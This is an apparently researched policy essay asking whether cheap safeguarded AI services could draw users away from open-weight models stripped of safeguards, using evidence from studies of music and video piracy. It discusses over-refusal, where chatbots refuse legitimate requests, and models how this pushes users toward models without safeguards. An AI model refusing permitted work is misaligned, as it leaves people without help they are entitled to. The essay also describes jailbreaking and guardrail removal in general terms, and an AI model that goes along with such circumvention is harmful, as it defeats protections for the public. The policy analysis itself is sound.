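# Can convenient, safeguarded AI access reduce demand for open-weight and jailbroken models without safeguards?

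## What is the proposal, and when would it work?

Companies that run AI chatbots use safeguards, including training, filters and monitoring, meant to stop the chatbots from helping with harmful requests. A mainstream chatbot will normally refuse to explain how to make explosives from household items, for example. Some people want AI without these safeguards, so they run a model that has been altered not to refuse, or they get an ordinary chatbot to ignore its safeguards. Their purposes include pornography, research for a terrorist attack and cybersecurity work, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026. Nobody knows all the ways people use these models, because developers cannot see what people ask a model that runs on a private computer.

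One proposal is to compete with models that lack safeguards by offering safeguarded access, which means use of a model through a free or paid service that keeps its safeguards in place. If this access became cheap, easy and useful enough, most people who use open-weight or jailbroken models without safeguards might switch to it. The proposal aims for this shift, called displacement. The rival proposal is legal restriction, which would set rules, backed by penalties, on who may publish, host or use models that lack safeguards.

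No single document founded the proposal, but Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, comes closest to stating it. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects that if governments restrict access to downloadable models and offer nothing in their place, demand will move to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled hardware, where auditors see less of it. If governments also offer monitored cloud services at subsidised prices, he expects more of the activity to stay in view, except among people who are trying to evade oversight. This is a large exception because those people are the main concern of safety policy. Gomes considers subsidised access only alongside restriction, and does not ask whether it would work alone. He prefers a different approach, which is to leave the models open and build verifiable controls into the chips that run them.

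His evidence for displacement is indirect, because neither of his examples involves anyone switching between a safeguarded service and a model without safeguards. The first is a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia processors, which shows that buyers cut off from hardware look for another way to get it. The second is a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows that some employees ignore workplace bans, but "public AI tools" would include ordinary chatbots with safeguards.

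Some members of Congress support restricting AI models, but which models the restrictions would cover is still unsettled. On 19 November 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. It would impose federal safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, with civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a dangerous model, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The announcement does not mention models that anyone can download. A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI firms, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Such powers are most effective before release, because a developer loses control of a model's parameters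 once it publishes them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the law can then work only at the right chokepoints.

Few people openly call for a ban on open-weight models. In the summer of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander looked for leaders of the anti-open side for his Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, and found nobody who admitted to being one. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies had just signed a letter in favour of open models. Supporters argue that criminals will get such models whatever the law says, and that everyone else needs them for defence. Those who favour restriction argue that even if a developer trains a model not to hack, anyone can download it and retrain it to hack. Alexander stayed neutral, mostly because he expects governments to act fast after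 the first serious incident and sees little to gain from fighting over the issue before then.

The two responses can also conflict, because a restriction can remove safeguarded access. Khawam recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's hosted models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

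### Three kinds of model

Much of the public argument fails to distinguish open-weight models that still have safeguards from those whose safeguards have been removed. An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, or "weights", so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Most are released with refusal training, much like hosted chatbots. A model without safeguards is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by security researchers at 10a Labs, similarly limits "uncensoring" to techniques that deliberately remove guardrails typically present at release.

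People choose ordinary open-weight models for many reasons unrelated to refusals. Gomes stresses that most countries lack the computing power to train their own model, and that a small downloaded one lets them adapt AI to local needs without sending data to a foreign company. Alexander's reason is that users can own an open-weight model in a way they never own a subscription. Removing the safeguards is a further step, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to take it. The number of open-weight downloads is therefore a poor measure of demand for models without safeguards. For example, a hospital might run an unaltered open-weight model on its own servers to keep patient records in the building. If it switched to a cheaper hosted service, use of open-weight models would fall without making anyone safer.

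A jailbroken model is one that a user has induced to ignore its safeguards without changing its parameters. The model is often hosted, in which case the user is already a customer of the safeguarded service. The company can still monitor the conversation and close the account, which no developer can do to a copy on somebody's laptop. Lowering the price of the hosted service also lowers the price of using a jailbroken version of it, so lower prices can't be what reduces jailbreaking. If the proposal reduces jailbreaking at all, it must do so by cutting over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests, so that fewer people have a reason to try.

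### Where the idea comes from

The idea of beating an illicit supplier by serving customers better predates chatbots. Its best-known form comes from Gabe Newell, co-founder of Valve, which runs the online PC game shop Steam. The usual source is a November 2011 interview with a student newspaper, *The Cambridge Student*, in which he called piracy "almost always a service problem and not a pricing problem". GameWatcher (2011) was reporting the passage by 28 November, and Kotaku Australia reprinted it. Newell compared a pirate who supplies a game anywhere in the world at any hour with a legal seller who locks the same game by region, releases it three months late and sells it only in physical shops. He added that most copy protection makes the legal product worse by restricting what buyers can do with it or leaving them unsure.

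Newell had been making this argument for years. In a keynote speech in February 2009, which ABC News covered in *DICE* (2009), he said that on service "the pirates are way ahead of us". In an Australian television interview the same year, which GamesRadar+ revisited in *A 16-year-old, 180p clip of Valve's Gabe Newell nailing the piracy issue* (2026), he said that pirates are clearly willing to spend money, since they own $2,000 computers and pay $50 a month for an internet connection. He called price one of the "less important" factors. By October 2011, on a conference panel in Seattle that GeekWire transcribed, he was saying that piracy "is not a pricing issue" at all. In the student interview a month later, he qualified this with "almost always". His 2009 claim about price is much easier to defend than the one he made in Seattle.

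Newell cites Russia each time. Others had warned Valve that Russians would pirate everything. He says Russian customers pirated games because the legal versions arrived six months late and weren't in Russian, and that Valve's piracy problem there disappeared once it released translated games on the same day as elsewhere. By the time of the Seattle panel, Russia was Valve's second-largest market in continental Europe in dollars, after Germany.

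Newell had a commercial interest in this story. Sales in Russia could have risen without any fall in piracy, because the new customers may have been people who previously played nothing. Translation, release dates and the way people bought games all changed at the same time, and Newell offered no comparison with a similar country where Valve had changed nothing. Steam also didn't always live up to the theory. Matt Peckham, who wrote the ABC News piece, noticed that British customers were waiting twelve hours longer than Americans for a new strategy game on Steam that week.

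The claim is also harder to apply to AI. Russian pirates and Valve offered the same games, so Valve could match the pirates completely. An AI company that keeps its safeguards has decided not to supply some of what some users want.

### How researchers test claims like Newell's

To tell whether a better legal service reduces piracy, a researcher has to estimate how much piracy there would have been without it. In a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one, so the researcher can compare the two.

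Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used AI chatbot logs as a natural experiment. The same model, given nearly identical prompts, sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Because this variation is random, any difference in what users do next comes from the refusal. For about half of the models he could measure precisely, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The rest showed no clear effect. One of them seemed to keep more users when it refused, but Kireyev traced this to persistent users retrying the request. He could measure whether users left, but not where they went.

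Such comparisons usually use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected one. Suppose a film service opens in one country, and illegal downloads there fall from 100 per household to 80. In a similar country without the service, they fall from 100 to 95. The estimated effect is a drop of 15, because downloads would probably have fallen by 5 anyway. The method assumes that without the service, downloads would have fallen by the same amount in both countries, and nobody can observe whether they would have. A randomised experiment avoids this assumption by assigning the service by lottery.

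Price elasticity is the percentage change in use for a one percent change in price. Speaking in Seattle, Newell said that Valve had quietly varied the price of one game and found that revenue stayed the same, because sales rose just enough to offset each price cut. He called this "perfectly elastic", but as GeekWire's readers pointed out in the comments, the correct term is unit elasticity, a value of minus one. Valve then cut a price by 75% in a heavily advertised sale. With unit elasticity, it would have sold four times as many copies and revenue would not have changed. Instead, revenue rose by a factor of 40, which at a quarter of the price means 160 times as many copies. Newell admitted that Valve did not understand these results, but they suggest that elasticity measured under one set of conditions is a poor guide to elasticity under another, and that a price cut raises sales more when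 people know about it.

For AI, the relevant quantity is the cross-price elasticity, or how much the use of models without safeguards changes when safeguarded access becomes one percent cheaper. Valve's tests did not measure this even for games, because Valve tracked its own sales and not pirated downloads.

### A viewer with three ways to watch a film

Newell contrasted price with service but did not say how a customer would trade one off against the other. Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Smith (2021) model that choice in *The Effect of Subscription Video-on-Demand on Piracy*. Their viewer has time for a fixed number of titles, L, and can get them in three ways. Pay-per-view offers every title at a price p each. A subscription charges a flat fee A for unlimited viewing of its catalogue, which may lack what the viewer most wants to see. The average loss from settling for something else is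 the misfit cost m. Piracy also offers every title. Learning how to pirate has a fixed cost F, and each pirated title has a marginal cost c, which covers poorer picture quality, a bad conscience and the risk of a lawsuit.

If the viewer watches x titles by pay-per-view, y by subscription and z by piracy, the aim is to make

V(x + y + z) − px − my − cz

as large as possible, where V is the pleasure of watching and x + y + z = L. The fee A and the learning cost F do not appear, because both were zero in the experiment for which the authors built the choice model: it gave free subscription channels to households that already knew how to pirate. The total number of titles is fixed, so V is the same whatever the viewer does and only the costs matter. All the viewing goes to whichever source has the lowest of p, m and c. A mixture appears only when two of them tie.

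This has implications that Newell's slogan lacks. If piracy has no marginal cost (c = 0), pirates will prefer it to any subscription that doesn't fully match their tastes, even a free one. A pirate who does use a legal service must therefore find piracy costly in some way. If pirates ignore a free subscription, piracy may be nearly costless or the catalogue may not suit them, and these problems have different remedies. Godinho de Matos and colleagues separate the two explanations by measuring fit, meaning how far a legal service supplies what a given user wants. If piracy does have a cost, the households whose tastes match the free catalogue should be the ones that pirate less.

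### The same choice for an AI user

Godinho de Matos and colleagues wrote about films. The adaptation to AI that follows is not theirs, and it uses invented numbers to show how the parts fit together.

There is one precedent for treating refusals this way. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) estimated a choice model from a website where people compare answers from two AI models and pick the better one. Proprietary models gave better answers and held larger market shares, but they refused more, which let weaker open models compete for risky prompts. Those competitors were open models in general, not specifically models without safeguards, so the finding is only indirect evidence here, but it suggests that users will accept a weaker model to get an answer.

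Most of the film terms carry over. The subscription fee A becomes the price of the safeguarded service, and F becomes the effort of getting a model without safeguards to run, which varies a lot between people. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, points out that a model anyone may download is still useless to a person who lacks the hardware, the skill or a decent interface. The effort has also been shrinking. NPR's reporters found that work that once took deep expertise had become far more accessible within months. The marginal cost c becomes mainly a loss of quality. Open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, and Alexander put the gap at about six months.

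Misfit has to mean something different for AI than for film. A film viewer who can't find one thriller watches another and loses a little. An AI user whose request is refused gets nothing for that request but full value for the others. Fit for AI is therefore the share of a user's requests that the service will answer, and the user can send the refused ones elsewhere. Using a mix of services can easily be the best choice for this user, whereas in the film version it requires two costs to be equal.

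In a simple example, a user has 100 tasks, each worth $1 if done well. The safeguarded service costs $20 and does well on every task it doesn't refuse. The model without safeguards is free, takes $5 worth of effort to set up, refuses nothing and delivers 70% of the value. Used alone, it is worth $70 − $5 = $65, regardless of what the safeguarded service does.

Suppose the safeguarded service refuses 5% of the tasks. Alone it yields $95 − $20 = $75. Adding the model without safeguards recovers 70 cents on each of the five refused tasks, $3.50 in all, but takes $5 of effort, which lowers the total to $73.50. The user therefore chooses only the safeguarded service. At 40% refusals, the safeguarded service alone yields $60 − $20 = $40, and both together yield $60 + $28 − $25 = $63. The model without safeguards alone yields $65, so the user chooses only that.

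If the company drops its price to zero but still refuses 40% of requests, the safeguarded service alone is worth $60, still less than its competitor. Together the two are worth $60 + $28 − $5 = $83, so the user keeps both.

| Refusals | Price of safeguarded service | Safeguarded service only | Model without safeguards only | Both | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 | $75 | $65 | $73.50 | Safeguarded service only |
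| 40% | $20 | $40 | $65 | $63 | Model without safeguards only |
| 40% | Free | $60 | $65 | $83 | Both |
| 100% | Free | $0 | $65 | $65 | Model without safeguards, with or without the other |

A price cut cannot make up for refusals. Once the user has the safeguarded service, adding the other model brings in 70 cents for every refused task and takes $5 worth of effort. For 100 tasks and a refusal rate r, it is worth adding when 70r is greater than 5, or when the service refuses more than about 7% of this user's requests. The price of the safeguarded service affects whether the user takes it up, but not whether the other model is worth keeping alongside it. Real refusal rates depend heavily on the provider, as *RefusalBench* (2026) found with prompts about biological research, and they also depend on the user's tasks.

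People who adopt a safeguarded service may therefore keep using the model without safeguards. In the third row of the table, a count of new subscribers would suggest success, and use of the model without safeguards does fall from 100 tasks to 40. The remaining 40 are exactly the tasks that the safeguarded service refused. They do little harm if they are all over-refusals, but if they are all dangerous, the price cut has displaced 60 harmless tasks and no harmful ones.

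The proposal should also do better at keeping new people from taking up models without safeguards than at winning back those who already use them. Someone who already has such a model running has already paid the $5, so they gain from keeping it at any refusal rate above zero, including the 5% at which a newcomer would never start. Households in the film experiment had likewise learned to pirate long before it began. A study of existing users may therefore underrate the proposal.

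This analysis makes the proposal look better than it is in some ways and worse in others. It assumes that users know in advance what the service will refuse, and it gives no value to privacy, which for some people is the only reason to run a model at home. It also assumes that the service loses exactly one task with each refusal. Kireyev's results suggest that a refusal sometimes makes people stop using a service altogether, which would make refusals more damaging than the table implies.

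Legal restriction could raise the set-up cost of models without safeguards by making them harder to find or riskier to hold. If a free service refuses 40% of what a newcomer asks, they give up on the other model once getting it costs more than $28. If the service refuses only 10%, the threshold falls to $7. On these numbers the two responses help each other, because the less a company over-refuses, the less the law has to raise the set-up cost. The user in the last row wants only what the service refuses, so they won't switch to it at any price. They would give up on the other model only if getting it cost more than $70, which is all it is worth to them.

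## Did piracy fall when legal streaming arrived?

Legal streaming reduced piracy, but by much less than Newell claimed for Russia, and most piracy continued in every case. In the main studies of film and television, adding or removing a legal source changed piracy of the affected titles by roughly 6% to 20%. Spotify's growth probably reduced music piracy too, though the size of that effect is harder to estimate.

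### Spotify and music piracy

Spotify is a good test of cheap, convenient access, because by early 2015 three-quarters of its 60 million users paid nothing and listened to adverts instead. *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2015) measured how Spotify's growth affected music sales and piracy. It used weekly Spotify counts for the 50 most-streamed songs in each of 21 countries, digital sales in the same countries, and illegal downloads of music by 8,000 artists through torrents, which let users copy files from each other. The three data sets overlap from April to December 2013.

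Comparing individual songs or artists gives a misleading answer. When people in a country streamed an artist more in a given week, they also pirated that artist more, by about one extra illegal download for every 47 extra streams. Songs also sold one more copy for every 14 extra streams. This is more likely because popular artists are streamed, bought and pirated more than because streaming encourages piracy and sales. Aguiar and Waldfogel adjusted for each artist's popularity across all the countries that week, but a singer who suddenly becomes famous only in Spain will still gain streams, sales and illegal downloads there at the same time.

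There is a second problem, which the economist Stan Liebowitz had pointed out in a 2004 study of radio. Even if playing a song really does sell that song, it may only draw buyers away from other songs. Songs on the radio tend to sell better than songs that are not, yet the American record industry collapsed as radio spread in the 1920s, and Liebowitz concluded that radio had displaced records. (Aguiar and Waldfogel point out that radio and record sales then grew together for fifty years, so his reading is open to dispute.)

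They therefore added up all the streams and all the illegal downloads in each country and week, and estimated

piracy = country effect + week effect + α × streams.

The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as the United States having more downloads and streams than Luxembourg. The week effect removes changes that happened everywhere at once, such as those at Christmas. The remaining variation shows whether piracy fell most where streaming grew most, and α is the change in illegal downloads for each additional stream. The method works if Spotify grew because people were discovering a new service. If it grew because people in some countries had become keener on music, α would be too high and would understate how much streaming displaced piracy.

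Spotify published figures only for its top songs, so the estimate had to be corrected for streams of all other songs. Spotify paid out $1 billion in 2014 at between 0.6 and 0.84 cents a stream, which implies that total streams were about 11 times those of the top 50 songs. After this correction, α was about −0.021, or one fewer illegal download for every 47 streams. The comparison of artists gave the same number with the opposite sign, by coincidence.

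A stream is a single play, and people play a downloaded song many times, so 47 streams for one download is not necessarily a lot. If pirates would have played each downloaded song about 47 times, streaming replaced their illegal listening one for one.

In Aguiar and Waldfogel's data on 21 countries in 2013, Spotify displaced one sale for every 49 streams and one pirated track for every 47. It seems to have drawn customers from legal shops about as readily as from piracy. Their best-known figure, one lost sale for every 137 streams, comes from American sales between 2013 and early 2015. Because the 137 and the 47 come from different data, comparing them doesn't show that Spotify reduced piracy three times as much as it reduced sales.

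The piracy estimate is also less reliable than it looks. The sales effect disappears when the United States is excluded, and the paper does not report the same check for piracy. In the US data alone, the piracy effect is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for a steady trend over time. The data cover only torrents, so people who switched to another kind of piracy would appear to have stopped. The published version, *As streaming reaches flood stage, does it stimulate or depress music sales?* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018), examined streaming services together and again found that they displace piracy, but could not separate the effect of one service from another.

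A free service that is hard to use away from a computer may even increase piracy slightly. In June 2011 the French streaming service Deezer limited free listening to five hours a month because the record companies insisted. Aguiar (2015), in *Let the Music Play?*, estimated the limit's effect from the browsing records of 5,000 French internet users. Deezer's free users visited unlicensed download sites up to 2% less than they would have without the limit, and licensed ones up to 2.9% less. The published version, Aguiar (2017), in *Let the music play?*, puts both at around 2%. Unlimited free streaming had apparently increased visits to both kinds of site. Aguiar suggests that free users discovered songs on Deezer, then looked for copies they could carry around because they could do little with the service away from a computer.

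That explanation is plausible, but some of the 2% may come from people who stopped pirating because they had bought a subscription, not because they discovered fewer songs. According to AFP's *Universal Music France loses case against streaming site* (2011), Deezer said that the limit drove away many free users and increased its number of paying customers fivefold. Paying customers did not face the limit, so they had less reason to pirate.

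### NBC leaves iTunes

The first good evidence on video comes from a pricing dispute between Apple and the American television network NBC, which supplied about 40% of the video in Apple's iTunes store. In 2007 NBC wanted more freedom to set its own prices, Apple refused, and by 1 December all of NBC's programmes had left the store. ABC, CBS and Fox stayed, so *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues, 2010) used them as a comparison group. It compared daily downloads from the most popular torrent site in the two weeks before the removal with those in the two weeks after. It counted only episodes from earlier seasons, because Apple had never sold NBC's new season.

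Piracy of NBC's programmes rose 11.4% more than piracy of the other networks' programmes, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.4% to 19.4%. Before the removal, piracy of the two groups had followed the same trend, and no similar gap opened in the same weeks of 2008. The increase was above 20% for comedy and science fiction and close to zero for drama, which fits the idea that younger viewers pirate more. Within two weeks, whole seasons of older NBC shows that nobody had been sharing on the site appeared there, including *Saved by the Bell* and *Xena: Warrior Princess*, while nothing comparable happened to the other networks. Sales of NBC's DVDs on Amazon did not change, so viewers who could no longer buy the downloads did not switch to DVDs.

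Pirated downloads rose by about 48,000 a day, a surprisingly large increase given that iTunes had been selling only 23,000 NBC episodes a day. Danaher and colleagues explain this by the one-time effort of learning to pirate. Once viewers who had lost iTunes learned how, every further episode was free, and they watched more than they used to buy. If so, some of them probably pirated other networks' shows as well. Piracy of those shows did rise by 5.8%, and if NBC's departure caused that rise, using them as the comparison group made the 11.4% estimate too low.

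This explanation is somewhat uncertain because the interval around the 48,000 estimate runs from 13,500 to 77,400, so the increase could have been smaller than the lost iTunes sales. The study also covers only two weeks of lost access and one pirate site.

### ABC joins Hulu

A natural experiment in the other direction came on 6 July 2009, when ABC added nine of its series to Hulu, a free, advert-funded streaming site. Hulu had been open for more than a year, so viewers already knew about it. *Understanding Media Markets in the Digital Age* (Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues, 2015) compared those nine series with 62 whose availability on Hulu did not change. Hulu carried only the five latest episodes of a series, so the study counted illegal downloads of those five.

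Over the following four weeks, downloads of the ABC series fell by 41% and downloads of the others by 23%. Both would have fallen anyway, since it was summer and the episodes were getting older. After adjusting for differences between episodes, Hulu reduced piracy of the ABC series by an estimated 18%. With only nine series, this could be chance, since a gap that large would appear about 13% of the time even if Hulu had no effect. Estimates over shorter periods are similar and slightly more certain, and there was no gap in the same weeks of 2008, when ABC had added nothing to Hulu.

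### Netflix fails to launch in Indonesia

Both American studies have a weakness, because anyone who pirated shows from NBC or ABC could also pirate shows from the networks in the comparison group. Lu, Rajavi and Dinner avoided this problem in *The Effect of Over-the-Top Media Services on Piracy Search* by comparing whole countries. Netflix opened in 130 new countries on 6 January 2016. Three weeks later, it was blocked in Indonesia by Telkom, the state-owned company that ran most of the country's fixed internet lines. Netflix had no permit, and Indonesia's film censors objected to violent and adult content. The study compared Indonesia with 40 other Asian countries where Netflix launched on the same day and remained available.

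Lu and colleagues counted Google searches that combined one of 302 Netflix titles with words that suggest a search for a pirated copy. An ordinary difference-in-differences comparison showed a 17.9% increase in Indonesia, but they did not trust it because searches in Indonesia and the other countries had followed different trends long before the block. They therefore built a synthetic control, a mix of other countries weighted to resemble Indonesia before the block. It was 43% Thailand and 38% Palestine, with smaller shares of the Philippines and India. Over the five months after the block, piracy searches were 19.7% higher in Indonesia than in the synthetic control.

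Piracy searches in Indonesia kept falling at the same pace as before, while in the synthetic country, built from countries that kept Netflix, they began to fall nearly three times as fast. The difference therefore reflects a faster decline where Netflix stayed available, rather than a surge of piracy in Indonesia.

The researchers also found a larger gap for titles with little dialogue (27.4%) than for titles with a lot (9.7%). Nearly all of the titles were in English, so most Asian viewers got more out of those with little dialogue. This is some evidence that Netflix displaced more piracy where it offered people something they could enjoy.

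To test whether the Indonesian result could be chance, Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the other 40 countries as if the block had happened there. On their preferred measure, which compares the gap after the block with how well the mixture had matched the country before it, Indonesia stood out more than any of the 40. On the size of the gap alone, it ranked third among the countries with a reasonable match, behind Myanmar and Nepal, which had no block. The data are also thin, coming from five English search phrases for each title and about 16,000 searches a month in a country with 53 million internet users. In later years, though, searches of this kind were correlated with visits to pirate sites, at 0.59 in Indonesia.

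### Withdrawing legal supply compared with adding it

NBC returned to iTunes in September 2008, and piracy of its programmes fell by 7.7% relative to the other networks. This was less than the earlier rise, and Danaher and colleagues take it as a sign that people are hard to win back once they have learned to pirate. If they are right, a legal supplier that leaves causes a rise in piracy that its return does not fully reverse. The same could happen in AI if a company tightens its safeguards and some users switch to models without any. Those users might not all come back when the company later reduces over-refusal.

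The theory is reasonable, but NBC's return is poor evidence for it. The network came back just as the new television season began, when premieres prompt people to look for old episodes and downloads vary widely from day to day. The margin of error on the 7.7% fall runs from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a tenth, a range that includes both a complete reversal and no effect.

The other additions don't suggest that adding supply has a weaker effect than withdrawing it. ABC's arrival on Hulu cut piracy by an estimated 18%, and Netflix's arrival in Asia cut it by about as much. A study of older films that one studio released on iTunes in 2012 found a smaller fall of 6.5%, according to MESA's *Streaming Sharing Stealing* (2016), a set of slides from an entertainment industry keynote. The size of the effect may depend more on how people paid. Piracy fell by only 6.5% and 7.7% in the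 two iTunes cases, where viewers paid for each title, while Hulu was free and Netflix charged a flat fee. Lu and colleagues also suspect that iTunes had a smaller effect because it sold programmes one at a time. This explanation is a guess based on four cases from different years and countries, but it would support the proposal for AI if true.

These four video studies all measure piracy of particular titles, not how many people pirate or how much they take in total. A viewer who finds an ABC comedy on Hulu may pirate something else instead. Detecting that requires tracking everything a household downloads, as Godinho de Matos and colleagues did in their experiment with free subscriptions.

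### How a legal launch can advertise piracy

A launch also makes people want what the new service sells, and some of them will get it elsewhere. Economists call this market expansion. Lu and colleagues give the example of a *New York Times* article about women in prison that was part of the promotion for the Netflix series *Orange Is the New Black*. A reader without a Netflix subscription could want to see the show and look for a pirated copy.

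They tested for this by separating the 49 titles that Netflix had made or distributed exclusively from the 253 that it licensed from others. The gap in piracy between Indonesia and the synthetic country was about 24% for licensed titles but only about 5% for exclusive ones. Displacement alone would have made the gap larger for exclusive titles, because Indonesians blocked from Netflix had no other legal way to watch them but could still find many of the licensed titles through other legal sources. Lu and colleagues conclude that in the countries where Netflix launched, its publicity for its own shows led some viewers to pirate them, which cancelled much of the displacement. They considered and rejected the explanation that exclusive titles were harder to find on pirate sites.

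Publicity can also help the legal service. When ABC joined Hulu, piracy of the other networks' shows also dropped more than usual, possibly because people who came for ABC found other things to watch on the site, though Danaher and colleagues could not check this.

In both the Netflix and Deezer cases, the legal service reduced piracy least, or increased it, when it made people want something it didn't offer in the form they wanted. A safeguarded chatbot could have a similar effect. Someone who has never used AI might learn from a free service how useful AI is, have a request refused, and then look for a model that will answer. The piracy studies can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

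### Piracy in Europe up to 2026

The natural experiments cover only weeks or months. The best measured longer series comes from the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which divides visits to pirate sites, tracked by the company MUSO, by the number of internet users aged 15 to 74 (Bornas Cayuela, 2026, *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union*). The series begins in 2017, when Spotify and Netflix were already well established in Europe, so it can show whether piracy kept falling after that but not what happened when they arrived.

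Music piracy fell between 2017 and 2020, according to Wolters Kluwer's *EUIPO publishes report on Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union*. But it has been rising since the beginning of 2023, according to Poland Insight's *Europeans access illegal online content 10 times a month*. This rise counts against the view that streaming solved music piracy, because a listener in 2023 could hear almost any song legally and for free by putting up with adverts.

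Film and television piracy also fell between 2017 and 2020, apart from a temporary increase for films in the spring of 2020, when much of Europe was in lockdown. Total piracy fell by 34% over those years, according to Broadcast and CableSat. It then rose by 3.3% in 2022, mostly because of television, films and manga, according to Digital TV News' *EU digital piracy up 3.3% in 2022*. In 2023 film and television piracy stayed level. The average internet user in the EU was visiting pirate sites about ten times a month, five of them for television.

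EUIPO published no study in 2025, and its newest data end in 2024, so the evidence for 2025 and 2026 comes from surveys. In Italy, 37% of people pirated films, programmes or sport in 2025, according to a survey for the anti-piracy body FAPAV (Pekic, 2026, *Italy*). There were 4% fewer pirates than in 2024 and 7% fewer than in 2023. FAPAV attributes the fall to a recent anti-piracy law and the blocking of illegal sites. The law may also have made people less willing to admit piracy in surveys, and 60% of respondents now think pirates are likely to be caught.

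Legal services have kept a large paying audience while piracy has remained common. In 2025, 32.7% of internet users in the EU paid for a film, series or sports streaming service and 23.0% paid for music, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *Streaming surged to Europe's top pick* (2026). The share paying for video ranged from 9.3% in Bulgaria to 63.9% in Ireland. Some of the people who paid for video probably also pirated it.

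### Did splitting up the catalogues bring video piracy back?

A popular explanation for the rise in piracy in 2022 is that programmes had been split across too many legal services. In the mid-2010s, a Netflix subscription covered much of what people wanted to watch. Studios then took their programmes back and opened their own services, and a viewer who wanted everything had to pay for four or five of them. On this account, people went back to piracy because it was once again the only place that had everything.

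The big music services all carry nearly the same songs, so if splitting catalogues causes piracy, video piracy should have risen relative to music piracy. Television and film did lead the increase in piracy in 2022, but manga, which was not affected by the splitting of video catalogues, was also part of that increase. In 2023, music piracy rose while film and television piracy stayed level, the opposite of the expected pattern. Two years of totals are a weak test, but a general revival of video piracy caused by fragmentation should be visible in them, and it isn't. The Italian decline from 2023 to 2025 also happened while catalogues were as divided as ever.

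EUIPO's count of ten visits a month leaves out pirate IPTV, which sells hundreds of television channels over the internet, usually with live sport and films, for one monthly fee. Subscribers log in once and then watch, so website visits are a poor measure of how much they use it. EUIPO does track visits to the sites where people sign up, which rose by 10% in 2023. A simulation in its report suggests that 1% of EU internet users could have subscribed within two years, according to TorrentFreak's *EU Research Links Youth Unemployment and Income Inequality to More Piracy*. An earlier industry estimate was much higher, at 4.5% of the population in 2021. The omission matters for the fragmentation argument because, if viewers have been moving from pirate websites to pirate IPTV, the main count would show piracy as flat when it was growing.

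Nearly one in ten Nordic homes, or 1.2 million households, had illegal IPTV in the spring of 2026 and paid about €20 a month for it, according to Telecompaper's *Nordic TV piracy access rate reaches 1 home in 10* (2026). These households are willing to pay for television. They pay a pirate more than many single streaming services cost, and they get everything in one place. Newell's theory would predict this in a fragmented market, but we would also expect it if legal sport were simply too expensive, and the Nordic figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

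A proper test of how fragmentation affects piracy would compare programmes that moved from a shared service to a separate one with similar programmes that stayed. The closest case is NBC's departure from iTunes, where most people bought television online. Piracy of NBC's shows rose by 11.4% when they left, and they did not move to an equally popular shop. Programmes that move to a rival service remain legally available to anyone willing to pay for it, so ordinary fragmentation probably has a smaller effect on a programme's piracy.

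Later events in Indonesia point the same way. A Malaysian competitor called iflix opened there in June 2016, while Netflix was still blocked, and from July the gap in piracy searches for Netflix's titles almost disappeared. Other things may have changed in those months, and Lu and colleagues warn against reading too much into this result. But if iflix was the reason, Indonesians who could not get Netflix were fairly content with a different catalogue. Viewers who accept substitutes that easily have little reason to pirate because their favourite programmes are spread across several services. But for sports fans, a match on another channel is no substitute for their own team's, and fragmentation has probably revived piracy most in live sport and IPTV.

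## How many pirates switch when the legal service is free?

Very few stop pirating altogether, at least in the first six weeks. The best evidence comes from the experiment behind the film-viewer model described earlier, in which Godinho de Matos and colleagues gave a free film and television package to households known to have pirated. Most of the households watched it, but on average the group was as likely to pirate as before. Households whose tastes the package suited did pirate less, so the experiment also gives some idea of what a free service must offer to draw people away from piracy.

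### A free package for known pirates

The experiment took place at a large telecommunications company that leads its country's pay-television market. The company sold a package of ten channels, eight with films and two with series, for $13 a month. New episodes of *House of Cards* and *Fargo* arrived within days of their American premieres, and subscribers could watch anything from the past week on demand. The package had about 800 titles and worked much like a small streaming service.

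To find out who was pirating, the researchers used a firm that monitors the busiest exchanges on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, and logs the IP address of everyone it sees taking part. A separate company matched those addresses to customer accounts in encrypted form, so the researchers handled only anonymous data.

The company started with a sample of 18,000 households that had appeared in the logs in April or May 2014 and did not subscribe to the package at the time. It dropped those that had outdated set-top boxes, had opted out of promotions, never used their television and internet service during the experiment or cancelled it, which left 10,225. In mid-December it gave a randomly chosen half the package free for 45 days as a Christmas present. The channels switched on automatically, and the company told each household by email and text message that the gift would last until the end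 of January.

Households with the gift watched 4.6% more television than the others, about 12 extra minutes a day. They downloaded 4.2% less data from the internet and uploaded 4.5% less. But about three-quarters of the households in each group used BitTorrent for films or series during the experiment. The groups differed by half a percentage point, and the margin of error rules out a fall in BitTorrent use of much more than two points.

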